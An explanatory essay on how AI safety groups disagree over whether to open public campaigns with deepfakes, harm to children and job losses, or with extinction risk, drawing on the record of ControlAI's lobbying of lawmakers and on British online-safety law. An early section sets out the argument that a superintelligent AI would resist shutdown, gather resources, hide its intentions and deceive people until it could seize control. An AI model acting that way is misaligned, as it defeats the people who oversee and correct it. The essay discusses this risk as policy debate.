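# Disputes within AI safety advocacy over leading with deepfakes, children or jobs

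## The groups, the harms and the question that divides them

AI safety advocacy is campaigning and lobbying by groups motivated mainly by fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly killing everyone. For about a decade, the cause had little to do with the general public. Its wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to get elite institutions to take the danger seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, and the money paid to train people who went on to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. More recently, the groups have turned to voters. They buy adverts, sponsor YouTube videos and hold protests, so they have had to decide what to say first to people who have never thought about the subject.

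AI safety advocates disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which harms to lead with. Some want to open with present harms, which AI already causes or is widely felt to be causing, such as sexual deepfakes (fake nude or pornographic images of real people), chatbots that hurt children, and jobs lost to automation. Others think a group that fears AI will cause human extinction should open with that risk.

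### Why some people expect extinction

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The usual argument for it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argues that such a machine is possible, since evolution produced the human brain by crude trial and error and it would be strange if the result were the best possible. It may arrive within years, and unless its makers take great care, it may end up with goals that give human welfare no special place. Its intelligence would not protect us, because a very capable system could have almost any final goal, and nearly every goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and hides its intentions until it is strong enough to win. It would not need robots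 if it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. The outcome would be loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer direct or stop AI systems, and perhaps extinction after that.

Häggström, a mathematician sympathetic to AI safety, grants that nobody has proved the step about goals. The Inquirer reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Yet the fear is common among people who build these systems. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2024). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Four days later Anthropic's chief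 executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of rogue AI agents could take control of the internet within half a year (Berkowitz, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

Most people on both sides of the dispute over messaging think extinction is the worst thing AI could do. They disagree about whether to lead with that risk when addressing the public.

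### The groups

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold over the danger from AI and protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. The group wants to halt the development of more powerful AI models, by agreement or by law, and seeks support from ordinary citizens. It is still small. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, writing for the group, report volunteers in more than 15 countries, total funds of about $600,000 since 2023 and a largest protest of 300 people.

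PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. Holly Elmore founded it after a much-publicised 2023 open letter called for a pause. It tries to influence the American public and elected officials through the press, local volunteer groups and constituent meetings. It says it aims to move the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in politics without seeming extreme, to include not building dangerous AI.

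ControlAI talks mainly to lawmakers, and to the journalists and video makers who might reach everyone else. Andrea Miotti founded this British nonprofit, which also has an American arm, and it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence; by ControlAI's own count it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. (Earlier it ran a campaign against deepfakes.)

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, says it aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. For years it addressed mostly experts and officials, but in February 2026 it launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at the public. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) covers the campaign.

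The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, was slower to take up public persuasion. Its leading figures spent decades treating it as a distraction from technical work, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Then its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and toured to promote it. In a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Kaste (2025) described Soares's message that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

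The Center for AI Safety does technical and policy research aimed at researchers and officials, and has a lobbying arm. It also incubated Humans First, which launched as a nonpartisan group in March 2026. Since April, Humans First has addressed conservative voters, with Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser and longtime supporter of Donald Trump, as its chair. This account comes from Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer's main funder has also given the Center more than $10 million.

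AI ethics is a separate tradition from AI safety, with mostly different people. Its researchers and campaigners work on discrimination, surveillance, labour and corporate power in AI systems that already exist. The coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan, which the AI Now Institute has promoted, includes the president of a nurses' union, who wants to protect patients from an industry rushing for profit, and the head of a Memphis anti-pollution group, who objects to the harm data centres do to the environment and to historically oppressed communities. Relations between AI ethics and AI safety are poor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström quotes this remark and considers it exaggerated, though less so than one might wish. He lists disinformation made with deepfakes among the usual concerns of AI ethics, so a safety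 group that takes up deepfakes is joining work that people in AI ethics had already begun.

### What a campaigner gets from each harm

A deepfake has a particular victim, often a woman or a schoolgirl, and campaigners can explain the injury in one sentence. Women's organisations are ready supporters. Campaigners can also build on existing law. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, so campaigners can ask for enforcement or a tougher version without having to introduce a new idea.

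Campaigns that lead with children can find a constituency even more easily, because parents live in every electoral district and already meet. The frame (the harm or value through which a message presents AI to its audience) need not involve any technical subject. In one Future of Life Institute advert, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates that shaped their elders. Campaigners also have bills to support. Spitfire News reported that Humans First backed the Florida AI Bill of Rights, a proposal by Governor Ron DeSantis that had cleared the state senate.

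Job loss may affect far more people than deepfakes do, but its victims are harder to identify, because a graduate who cannot find work seldom knows whether AI is the reason. The issue does give campaigners organised allies in unions, which have members, money, lawyers and long experience of lobbying. There are also bills to rally behind, such as the one that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 to make large employers report layoffs due to AI.

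Extinction, by contrast, has no victims yet, and surveys rank it last among the public's worries about AI. Da Rui and Fournes complain that policymakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". But in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily halt advanced AI development.

### Two minutes at a parents' meeting

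Suppose a volunteer from an AI safety group has two minutes to speak at a secondary school parents' meeting. She has come because she thinks AI may kill her children. What she says depends on which of four strategies her group has chosen.

She can open with a present harm and widen the message later. She tells the audience about a fourteen-year-old whose classmates ran her school photograph through an app and shared the result, then asks them to sign a letter supporting a stricter law. In the last twenty seconds, or at a second meeting for those who signed, she adds that AI companies are also trying to build systems nobody knows how to control. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now and worries most about extinction, defends this approach in Transformer, saying "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The campaign group Humans in Control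 combines both messages in its slogan, "Protecting people today, safeguarding humanity tomorrow". The Future of Life Institute (2026) likewise framed its campaign in five American states around residents' safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare.

Or she opens with extinction, saying that some of the people building the most powerful AI think it could kill everyone, including everyone in the hall. The letter on the table asks the local representative to support a ban on superintelligence. If a parent brings up deepfakes, she answers and returns to extinction. ControlAI takes this approach with legislators, telling them what is at stake "without mincing words", according to its *2025 Impact report*. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, does the same with strangers in bars, airports and taxis. At a training event for video makers that the Inquirer attended, he said that he tells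 them "I think we might all die" and they ask to hear more.

A group that organises around one demand would have its speaker say very little about motives. She might tell the crowd that some of them came about deepfakes, some are worried about work and some may fear worse, but that they all want companies to stop building more powerful models until they can show that these are safe. The "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October 2026 had this design. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August, organised it. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page include the Women's March, National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race, whose protests are about superintelligence. Activists took part across 50 cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that about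 two dozen turned up outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, with signs about unelected technology companies and the water that data centres use.

PauseAI only partly belongs here. Da Rui and Fournes say a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", but they also want it to have one reason for it, and they describe a movement focused squarely on catastrophic risk. PauseAI US describes itself more broadly, as a coalition of Americans of all political affiliations and ages, "from AI experts to AI novices".

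Under the remaining strategy, a children's charity sends a speaker in place of the safety group's volunteer. The speaker spends both minutes on chatbots and school photographs, never mentions extinction and may well think the idea absurd. The safety group spends the evening preparing a briefing for a legislator, and leaves jobs to the unions and data centres to the neighbours. Plenty of local activism already works this way. Renee Spaziani helped to organise a protest against a data centre in New Jersey in the summer of 2026, with Humans First as the national partner. She learned who the chairwoman of Humans First was from a journalist that day. She told Transformer, "My focus is on opposing the data center."

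The talks in the school hall also have different results. A legislator could grant everything in the deepfake petition without addressing superintelligence. Everyone who signs after the extinction talk, however many or few, is calling for action on superintelligence. The single demand gets a nurse and a frightened programmer to sign the same sheet, but they may split as soon as someone offers one of them half of what they signed for. If the charity comes alone, the parents go home without having heard of extinction risk, and the safety group has no list of people to call.

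### What campaigners hope for and what they fear

Those who would start with present harms hope to gain recruits and political reach. They care about mobilisation, which means getting people to act (to sign, write, protest or vote) rather than only worry, and they expect people to act on what already affects them. PauseAI also sees a need for political reach. Da Rui and Fournes write that at the group's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

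The fears are more varied. One is dilution, in which campaigners weaken the extinction message or demand by adding other causes to it. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects that a populist movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction. A related fear is capture, in which allies or causes other than the founding ones take over a movement's direction. Da Rui and Fournes say one of the strongest objections to their own work is that a mass movement could drift or turn against AI in general. A third fear is that campaigners will look insincere. A parent who signed because of a deepfake and later learns the speaker's real reason for coming to the school may decide that the speaker was an opportunist. Opponents who want fewer limits on AI have already used a harsher word for Humans First, astroturf, which means an organised and funded campaign that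 its backers present as spontaneous grassroots feeling.

Critics from AI ethics object when safety groups lead with extinction and also when they lead with present harms. They say talk of extinction "sucks all the oxygen out of the room" and distracts from people whom AI is hurting now. But when a safety group does turn to those people, the critics accuse it of co-optation, meaning that it uses another group's cause or victims for its own ends.

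## The case for starting with harms people already feel

Advocates who want to lead with present harms think that governments will restrain AI companies only when voters insist on it, and that fear of extinction will never move many voters to do so.

Advocates of this approach argue that people find it hard to act on the risk of extinction but do act on threats to their work and their children. Once enough people do, politicians can lose seats over AI, and advocates expect them to respond with laws that make companies test their systems, report accidents and submit to outside oversight. Those laws would then give governments some control over the systems that might kill everyone.

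Safety groups emphasise votes because they cannot match the AI industry's political funding. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that lobbies and officials settle issues the public pays little attention to. AI is still one of those issues. In surveys across five countries, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Meanwhile Leading the Future, a network of American political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. Safety groups might still be able to make candidates fear losing parents' votes. Humans in Control, for instance, is organising in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, while candidates are still working out what they think about AI.

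### Why extinction is hard to act on

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, name three psychological barriers.

One argument for starting with harms people already feel is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their mortality hold more tightly to their existing beliefs and play down or reject whatever reminded them. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts readers' attention and then puts them off. People inside AI safety may find this hard to believe because warnings of mortal danger did move them, but according to the paper, they are unusual.

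People also underestimate exponential growth. If a measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every four months, it will double nine times in three years and reach 512. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects it to keep adding 1 every four months will predict 10. Warnings about superintelligence often depend on this kind of growth, because AI that helps to build better AI could improve faster and faster. These warnings sound absurd to a listener who expects linear growth, and knowing about the bias does little to prevent it.

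The remaining barrier is that people remember and engage with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The nearest reference points are films, which make the danger look like entertainment. Any parent, however, can imagine a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Such a case is also easy to call to mind, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the open letter of 2023. They rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots.

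Some advocates add that a story needs somebody to rescue to move people to act. A story in which everyone dies has no survivor to root for and no obvious role for the listener.

Nuclear war is hard to reconcile with this argument. The television film *The Day After* (1983) showed the end of ordinary life in America and did affect opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. This plausibly explains why viewers could relate the threat to themselves, but it doesn't rescue the claim that people look away from reminders of death, since a film about mass death should have made its audience look away too.

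The authors acknowledge that they inferred the barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments showing that these barriers apply to AI. The barriers plausibly explain why extinction does poorly in message tests, including the authors' own, where it came last, but they are not separate evidence that the message fails.

### Side roads and symptoms

If people won't start with extinction risk, campaigners have to find out which other concerns about AI they will respond to. Transformer describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his white-collar job, and a company is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school. Nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the daughter at college is talking about dropping out to work in construction. They can all feel that somebody is changing their lives without asking, even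 if they don't believe in superintelligence.

John Sherman, who calls present harms "side roads" to his real destination, wants safety groups to "run full speed ahead" towards people who are worried about them. He would send ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, because he thinks safety advocates sound like foreigners to everyone else. He wants to make unsafe AI bad for business. He thinks people mainly need persuading that they can make a difference, and that persuading them about superintelligence is not the hard part.

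Sherman's own history complicates his case. He knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth. Sherman describes himself as barely technical, so he resembled the ordinary listeners whom the extinction message supposedly cannot reach. His example does not refute a claim about most people, but it suggests that the message can persuade some people without a technical background.

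Alex McCoy, Head of Left Coalition at Humans First, goes further, arguing that the concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms" of a single problem, which is that investors and executives who answer to nobody are gathering enormous power in their companies. In McCoy's view, people who fear extinction have been fighting the same problem for a different reason. McCoy also borrows a rule from left-wing organising: put the people most affected at the centre, because they will fight hardest. For AI, these might be graduates who cannot find work or women humiliated by deepfakes, few of whom belong to the AI safety community.

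If McCoy is right, a mother angry about a chatbot and a programmer afraid of superintelligence have the same complaint, which is that a company took a risk with other people's lives and nobody could stop it. The mother can then join the campaign for her own reason, and the campaigner can talk about children without a hidden motive. She would have one if present harms were only a way to lead people to another subject.

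But the complaints about extinction risk and unaccountable billionaires only partly overlap. The usual argument for extinction risk is that nobody knows how to give a very capable system safe goals, which would be just as true if the lab were under perfect democratic control. A law that gave the public shares in AI companies, or seats on their boards, might satisfy much of the anger about billionaires while the companies went on building the same systems. McCoy's diagnosis fits better when the remedy is outside power to stop a company than when it is a fairer division of the profits.

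In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a twenty-year-old who had written online about extinction risk. Transformer also suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable once a small community had warned of the danger without building a broad coalition that could turn fear into political action. One attack is very little evidence, and the article itself notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

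### What the pressure is meant to produce

Parents' anger can help prevent extinction from AI only if it leads to the right kind of law. Trippenbach and colleagues call the link between that anger and the law "policy demand". Politicians who hear from many different groups at once have a reason to act, and the laws they pass can cover more than the original complaint.

Advocates of this approach give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. To prevent more deaths, a legislature could require companies to test models for safety before release, bring in independent auditors, make companies liable for harm, and protect employees who report problems. None of these measures is specific to children. A regulator with the legal right to check before release whether a model encourages self-harm could also check whether it would help with a biological weapon, or look for signs that it deceives its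 testers. The regulator would need different tests and staff, but it would not have to fight for access again.

The paper compares this approach with environmentalism, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply. It offers the comparison as a way of thinking, not a prediction, and describes how the plan could fail. Politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, parental controls or content warnings, which calm the public without building lasting capacity. Industry might also convince people that the whole campaign is a moral panic. To avoid these outcomes, campaigners would have to treat every early success as evidence for wider rules and keep pushing.

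Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mobilisation around everyday harms is necessary, though not sufficient, which is a much stronger claim than their evidence allows. In the same 2025 session, California passed one law on companion chatbots and another on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The frontier law requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Campaigns on everyday harms are supposed to lead to many of these rules, but the legislature wrote them for catastrophic risks from the start. Perhaps legislators already worried about chatbots were readier to vote for the frontier law, but the timing is equally consistent with two campaigns that succeeded separately.

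### From Molly Russell to the Online Safety Act

Advocates point to Britain as a case where concern about a child grew into a broad and lasting law. Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl, died in 2017 at the age of 14. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner found that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, according to *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) by Leigh Day, her family's solicitors. Two weeks later he recommended that the government consider setting up an independent regulator and passing legislation to protect children, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

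Advocates say the case changed the argument. Early coverage focused on harmful posts, which a family might see as its own problem. After the inquest, attention moved to the companies that design the feeds, and so to who should have power over them. The law that followed put duties on platforms in general and gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, the job of enforcing them.

However, the bill that became that law was already under way when the coroner reported. The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity that bears her name, responded in *Senior Coroner Andrew Walker Issues His Report To Prevent Future Deaths*, where it continued to call for Parliament to pass the bill without further delay. Her death and her family's campaigning made the bill more urgent and tied it to a real person, but it is impossible to say how much of the final Act they account for.

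The Online Safety Act's later history is a stronger precedent. The Molly Rose Foundation had said that the law did not have to be perfect because Parliament could strengthen it as needed, and Parliament has done so. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes how one new Act requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours and creates offences aimed at AI tools that generate such images, while another gives ministers the power to restrict children's access to social media. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act, and the government refused. So a law backed by worried parents has survived strong opposition and expanded to cover deepfakes, which played no part in Molly Russell's death.

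The law on children and AI has widened unevenly, with slower progress on chatbots. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act covers a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, one of the kinds of online service the Act defines, and some chatbots fall outside it. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that in 2026 Parliament made it a crime to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and gave ministers the power to make rules about illegal AI-generated content. In the debate of 18 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron objected that the proposed power left everything to a minister's discretion, did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content, so it failed to address harms to children. She said that if a chatbot entraps a child, the family has nowhere to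 turn.

Britain's action on protecting children online has not widened into control of frontier AI. On 8 September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, made a statement to the House of Commons on protecting children online. The next item that day was a separate debate on artificial superintelligence, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). By the following week, more than 70 members of both houses had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government had answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In November Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a principle for nations to rally behind. Britain will seek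 international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The gap has another cause besides slowness. The Online Safety Act regulates services through what they show their users. Loss of control could begin inside a company, while it trains a model or uses one for its own research, before the public has seen the model. Adding new offences to the Act would bring Parliament no closer to addressing that risk.

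Advocates who rely on the British example concede that the overlap between rules against everyday harms and rules for frontier AI is the least proven part of their case, and the part most worth testing. They add that even if the overlap turns out to be small, the work will still have produced safer products for children and more openness from companies. That will reassure people who care about both problems and think there is time to work on both, but it will do little to reassure someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

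### Job loss as a route to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), two philosophers at the University of Oslo, argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that anger over lost jobs could bring about an enforceable international ban on research into advanced AI, without regulation building up gradually first.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) defends waiting for an AI accident and then working very hard to turn the alarm into a ban. In response, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that a suitable accident will come. A very large accident might come too late, and a deceptive system might give no warning before it acts. Companies would explain away a small accident as a glitch, which is harder to do with mass unemployment.

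Their argument works only if AI replaces workers in many sectors faster than they can retrain. Speed matters because when jobs disappear gradually, workers tend to blame themselves for not keeping up, and governments can placate them with small concessions. The workers must then see AI as the common cause of their job losses, and unions must turn their anger into a demand for a halt to research, with help from employers and small businesses that also stand to lose. Labour movements must press that demand in many countries at once, before AI becomes dangerous enough to kill everyone. They reason that AI companies need income to keep their investors, so the companies will probably have to sell products that replace workers before they can afford to build anything lethal.

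If this approach worked, governments would freeze AI at a level where it could not take people's jobs and, as a side effect, protect humanity from extinction.

If only a sharp shock will rouse workers, then someone who wants the ban has reason to speed up automation and to oppose the labour protections and income payments that would soften the shock. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge this, and call such a strategy "ethically dubious" at the least. They also warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They defend the strategy partly on the ground that society already accepts automation as a permissible way of harming workers, since nearly everyone gains in the long run. But a campaigner who lets people lose their jobs in order to stop the technology cannot also appeal to the benefits it would have brought them.

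The arrangement would also have to stay secret. Unions would not follow people who had done nothing to save jobs, so some safety advocates would have to hasten automation while others befriended its victims, and the arrangement would collapse if it became known. Sherman and McCoy want to stand with people against harms that are already happening, and they propose nothing like this.

It is also unclear whether job loss makes people political. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred can answer that a sudden shock would feel different, but Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest that permanently banned automation across a whole field. The Luddites fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England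 and lost. The best counterexample Cappelen and colleagues offer is New Jersey's continuing ban on drivers pumping their own petrol.

The argument is weakest on international coordination. A ban on research protects humanity only if it holds wherever someone can build advanced AI, and, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, discontented workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy. A country that continued its research could expect faster growth than those that stopped, so each government would have a strong reason to wait for the others to stop first. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to coordinate if the threat is pressing enough, but they give no example of unions doing anything comparable. The shock they count on could also work against them, because the more an economy depends on AI, the harder the AI is to remove.

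## The case for starting with extinction

Other advocates think safety groups have underestimated their audience. They believe that lawmakers and voters can take the possibility of extinction seriously if somebody tells them about it plainly, and that most groups have been too timid to try. (A PauseAI organiser who once favoured recruiting through other harms has come round to this view.)

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds about AI, and their boldest remark was that future systems might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official worried instead that AI would start to improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe everyone out, and that this could begin within three years.

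In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that if an advocate seems embarrassed to believe that AI could kill everyone, listeners will notice and treat the belief as shameful. They are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a serious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also acknowledge. Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one actually believes, and he grants that arrogance and overconfidence put people off.

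The dinner is weaker evidence than it looks. The other guests had misjudged the official, who already believed in the danger and didn't need persuading.

Soares also cites the reception of his book before publication. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would yet do so in public, which limits how much their praise can help a campaign that needs votes.

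Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The bill stayed modest, the legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, thought the bill was slightly too controversial and a milder version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had never understood that it was about extinction. They objected that regulation would help China or protect established companies, as they might about any industry. He also thinks it looks suspicious to believe that everyone may die and then ask for annual reports.

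Soares admits the episode fits both readings. California's frontier AI law of 2025 passed after he wrote. It gives his friend's side some support, since it too relies mainly on reporting by the companies. Soares could answer that such a law will not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Alfour's four steps

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, proposed a four-step method for telling people about extinction: attention, information, persuasion and action.

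A campaigner first has to get people's attention, which ControlAI does with adverts for the public and unsolicited emails to politicians. She then informs them in writing, or at a meeting if they are politicians. After that, she has to persuade them to care about the issue and get them to act on it.

Alfour says that persuasion is the easiest step, and that ControlAI more or less skips it because people already want themselves and everyone else to stay alive. In his experience, most lawmakers have never heard that leading scientists and company heads think AI could cause extinction, or what it would take to prevent that. He most often shows them the one-sentence statement of 2023 as evidence.

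Getting lawmakers to act is harder, because one representative can do very little alone. Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls one who interrupted her to ask what to do, and who could otherwise "go home very aware and still not know". She now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

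If Alfour is right, many safety organisations have been working on the wrong problem, worrying about respectability and the Overton window as though lawmakers had heard the case about extinction risk and rejected it. He says experts warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction, superintelligence or binding rules, and that some recommended raising current issues instead.

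Alfour also charges, more harshly, that for a decade people in AI safety have kept inventing respectable alternatives to telling the public and lawmakers about extinction. Technical people can join an AI company's safety team or an organisation that tests its models. People interested in policy can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers, and donors can fund any of these. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible on its own, but he argues that together they form a pattern of avoidance, which he calls "the Spectre". He says it persists because it feels professional and avoids offending friends in AI companies. He includes ControlAI's own past in the pattern, since the group once ran short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, another figure in AI safety, considers the deepfakes campaign misleading.

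The claim about persuasion is open to doubt. A lawmaker who is easily persuaded to sign a statement may be very hard to persuade to vote for a law that costs rich companies a lot of money. To support the law, the lawmaker may have to accept the whole argument about superintelligence and keep believing it under pressure from lobbyists. Alfour answers that this distinction is easy to draw in hindsight, now that politicians have signed statements but not passed the laws. He wants to lead politicians through a series of public acts, each harder than the one before. That plan is sensible, but by proposing it he concedes that the early steps reveal little about the later ones.

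His experience also conflicts less than it seems to with the psychological barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, because a message about extinction could work badly in an advert and still work well in a meeting with a lawmaker. People can look away from an advert, but a lawmaker in a meeting can ask questions, and considering threats to the country is part of the job.

### Results and honesty

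Alfour argues on practical grounds that lawmakers respond when someone tells them about extinction. Alfour also argues on moral grounds that anyone who works on AI policy and believes in the danger is being dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear, even if keeping quiet would gain more support.

García Martínez calls honesty an obligation, and she also warns that campaigners who change their message to please one party will lose people's trust when the inconsistency shows. Soares similarly expects listeners to notice when someone is holding back, as in his remark about suspicious paperwork.

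The practical argument for opening with extinction could fail without weakening the moral one. This would happen, for example, if a trial found that lawmakers were twice as likely to vote for a ban on superintelligence when they heard about deepfakes first.

The moral argument also requires less than its supporters suggest. It doesn't apply to a speaker from a children's charity who came to talk about chatbots and has no other motive. It does apply to an advocate who proposes a chatbot law mainly to slow down AI, because the lawmaker will judge the law by whether it protects children, without knowing that the advocate has another reason for proposing it. But the advocate could fix this by disclosing her motive and her fear of extinction in a sentence or two, then returning to chatbots. Only the practical argument gives her a reason to start with extinction.

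### ControlAI's record with lawmakers

By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had signed on to its campaign. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. When García Martínez and her colleagues first showed their text to staffers and MPs, they were told that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

Signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Baroness Kidron, who had criticised the government's plans on chatbots and children, also signed, so the campaigns on extinction and child safety share at least some supporters.

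*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a colleague, is the most detailed assessment of the campaign. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare this conflict of interest. They report that 125 lawmakers supported the campaign by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among lawmakers who had not already backed the campaign, 48.5% signed after a meeting. About three employees did the outreach.

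García Martínez says support spread faster once the campaign had 40 to 50 names, because supporters began to introduce their colleagues. The totals don't show that this acceleration continued. ControlAI took about a year to gain its first 100 supporters, roughly eight a month, and passed that mark in December 2025. It added about five a month over the next five months. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still gave the total as more than 125 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

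But supporters were doing more. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that touched on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, Alex Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Browne, a former defence secretary who had signed the statement, argued publicly for a ban on a technology that "could extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026).

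ControlAI drafted the bill that Sobel introduced in September. It would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which adds that bills of this type very rarely become law. Stan reports that the MPs and peers who unsuccessfully asked the government to support it included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

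ControlAI has also taken the approach to Canada, the United States and Germany. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, and people from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026). In the United States, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. None of this shows that the group was behind the American bill to ban superintelligence, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* links to growing concern about AI agents.

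### What the signatures are worth

A critic within AI safety counted only 35 members of the 650-member House of Commons among the 112 British names. The critic then looked up five of those MPs at random. One, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or data centres and the climate.

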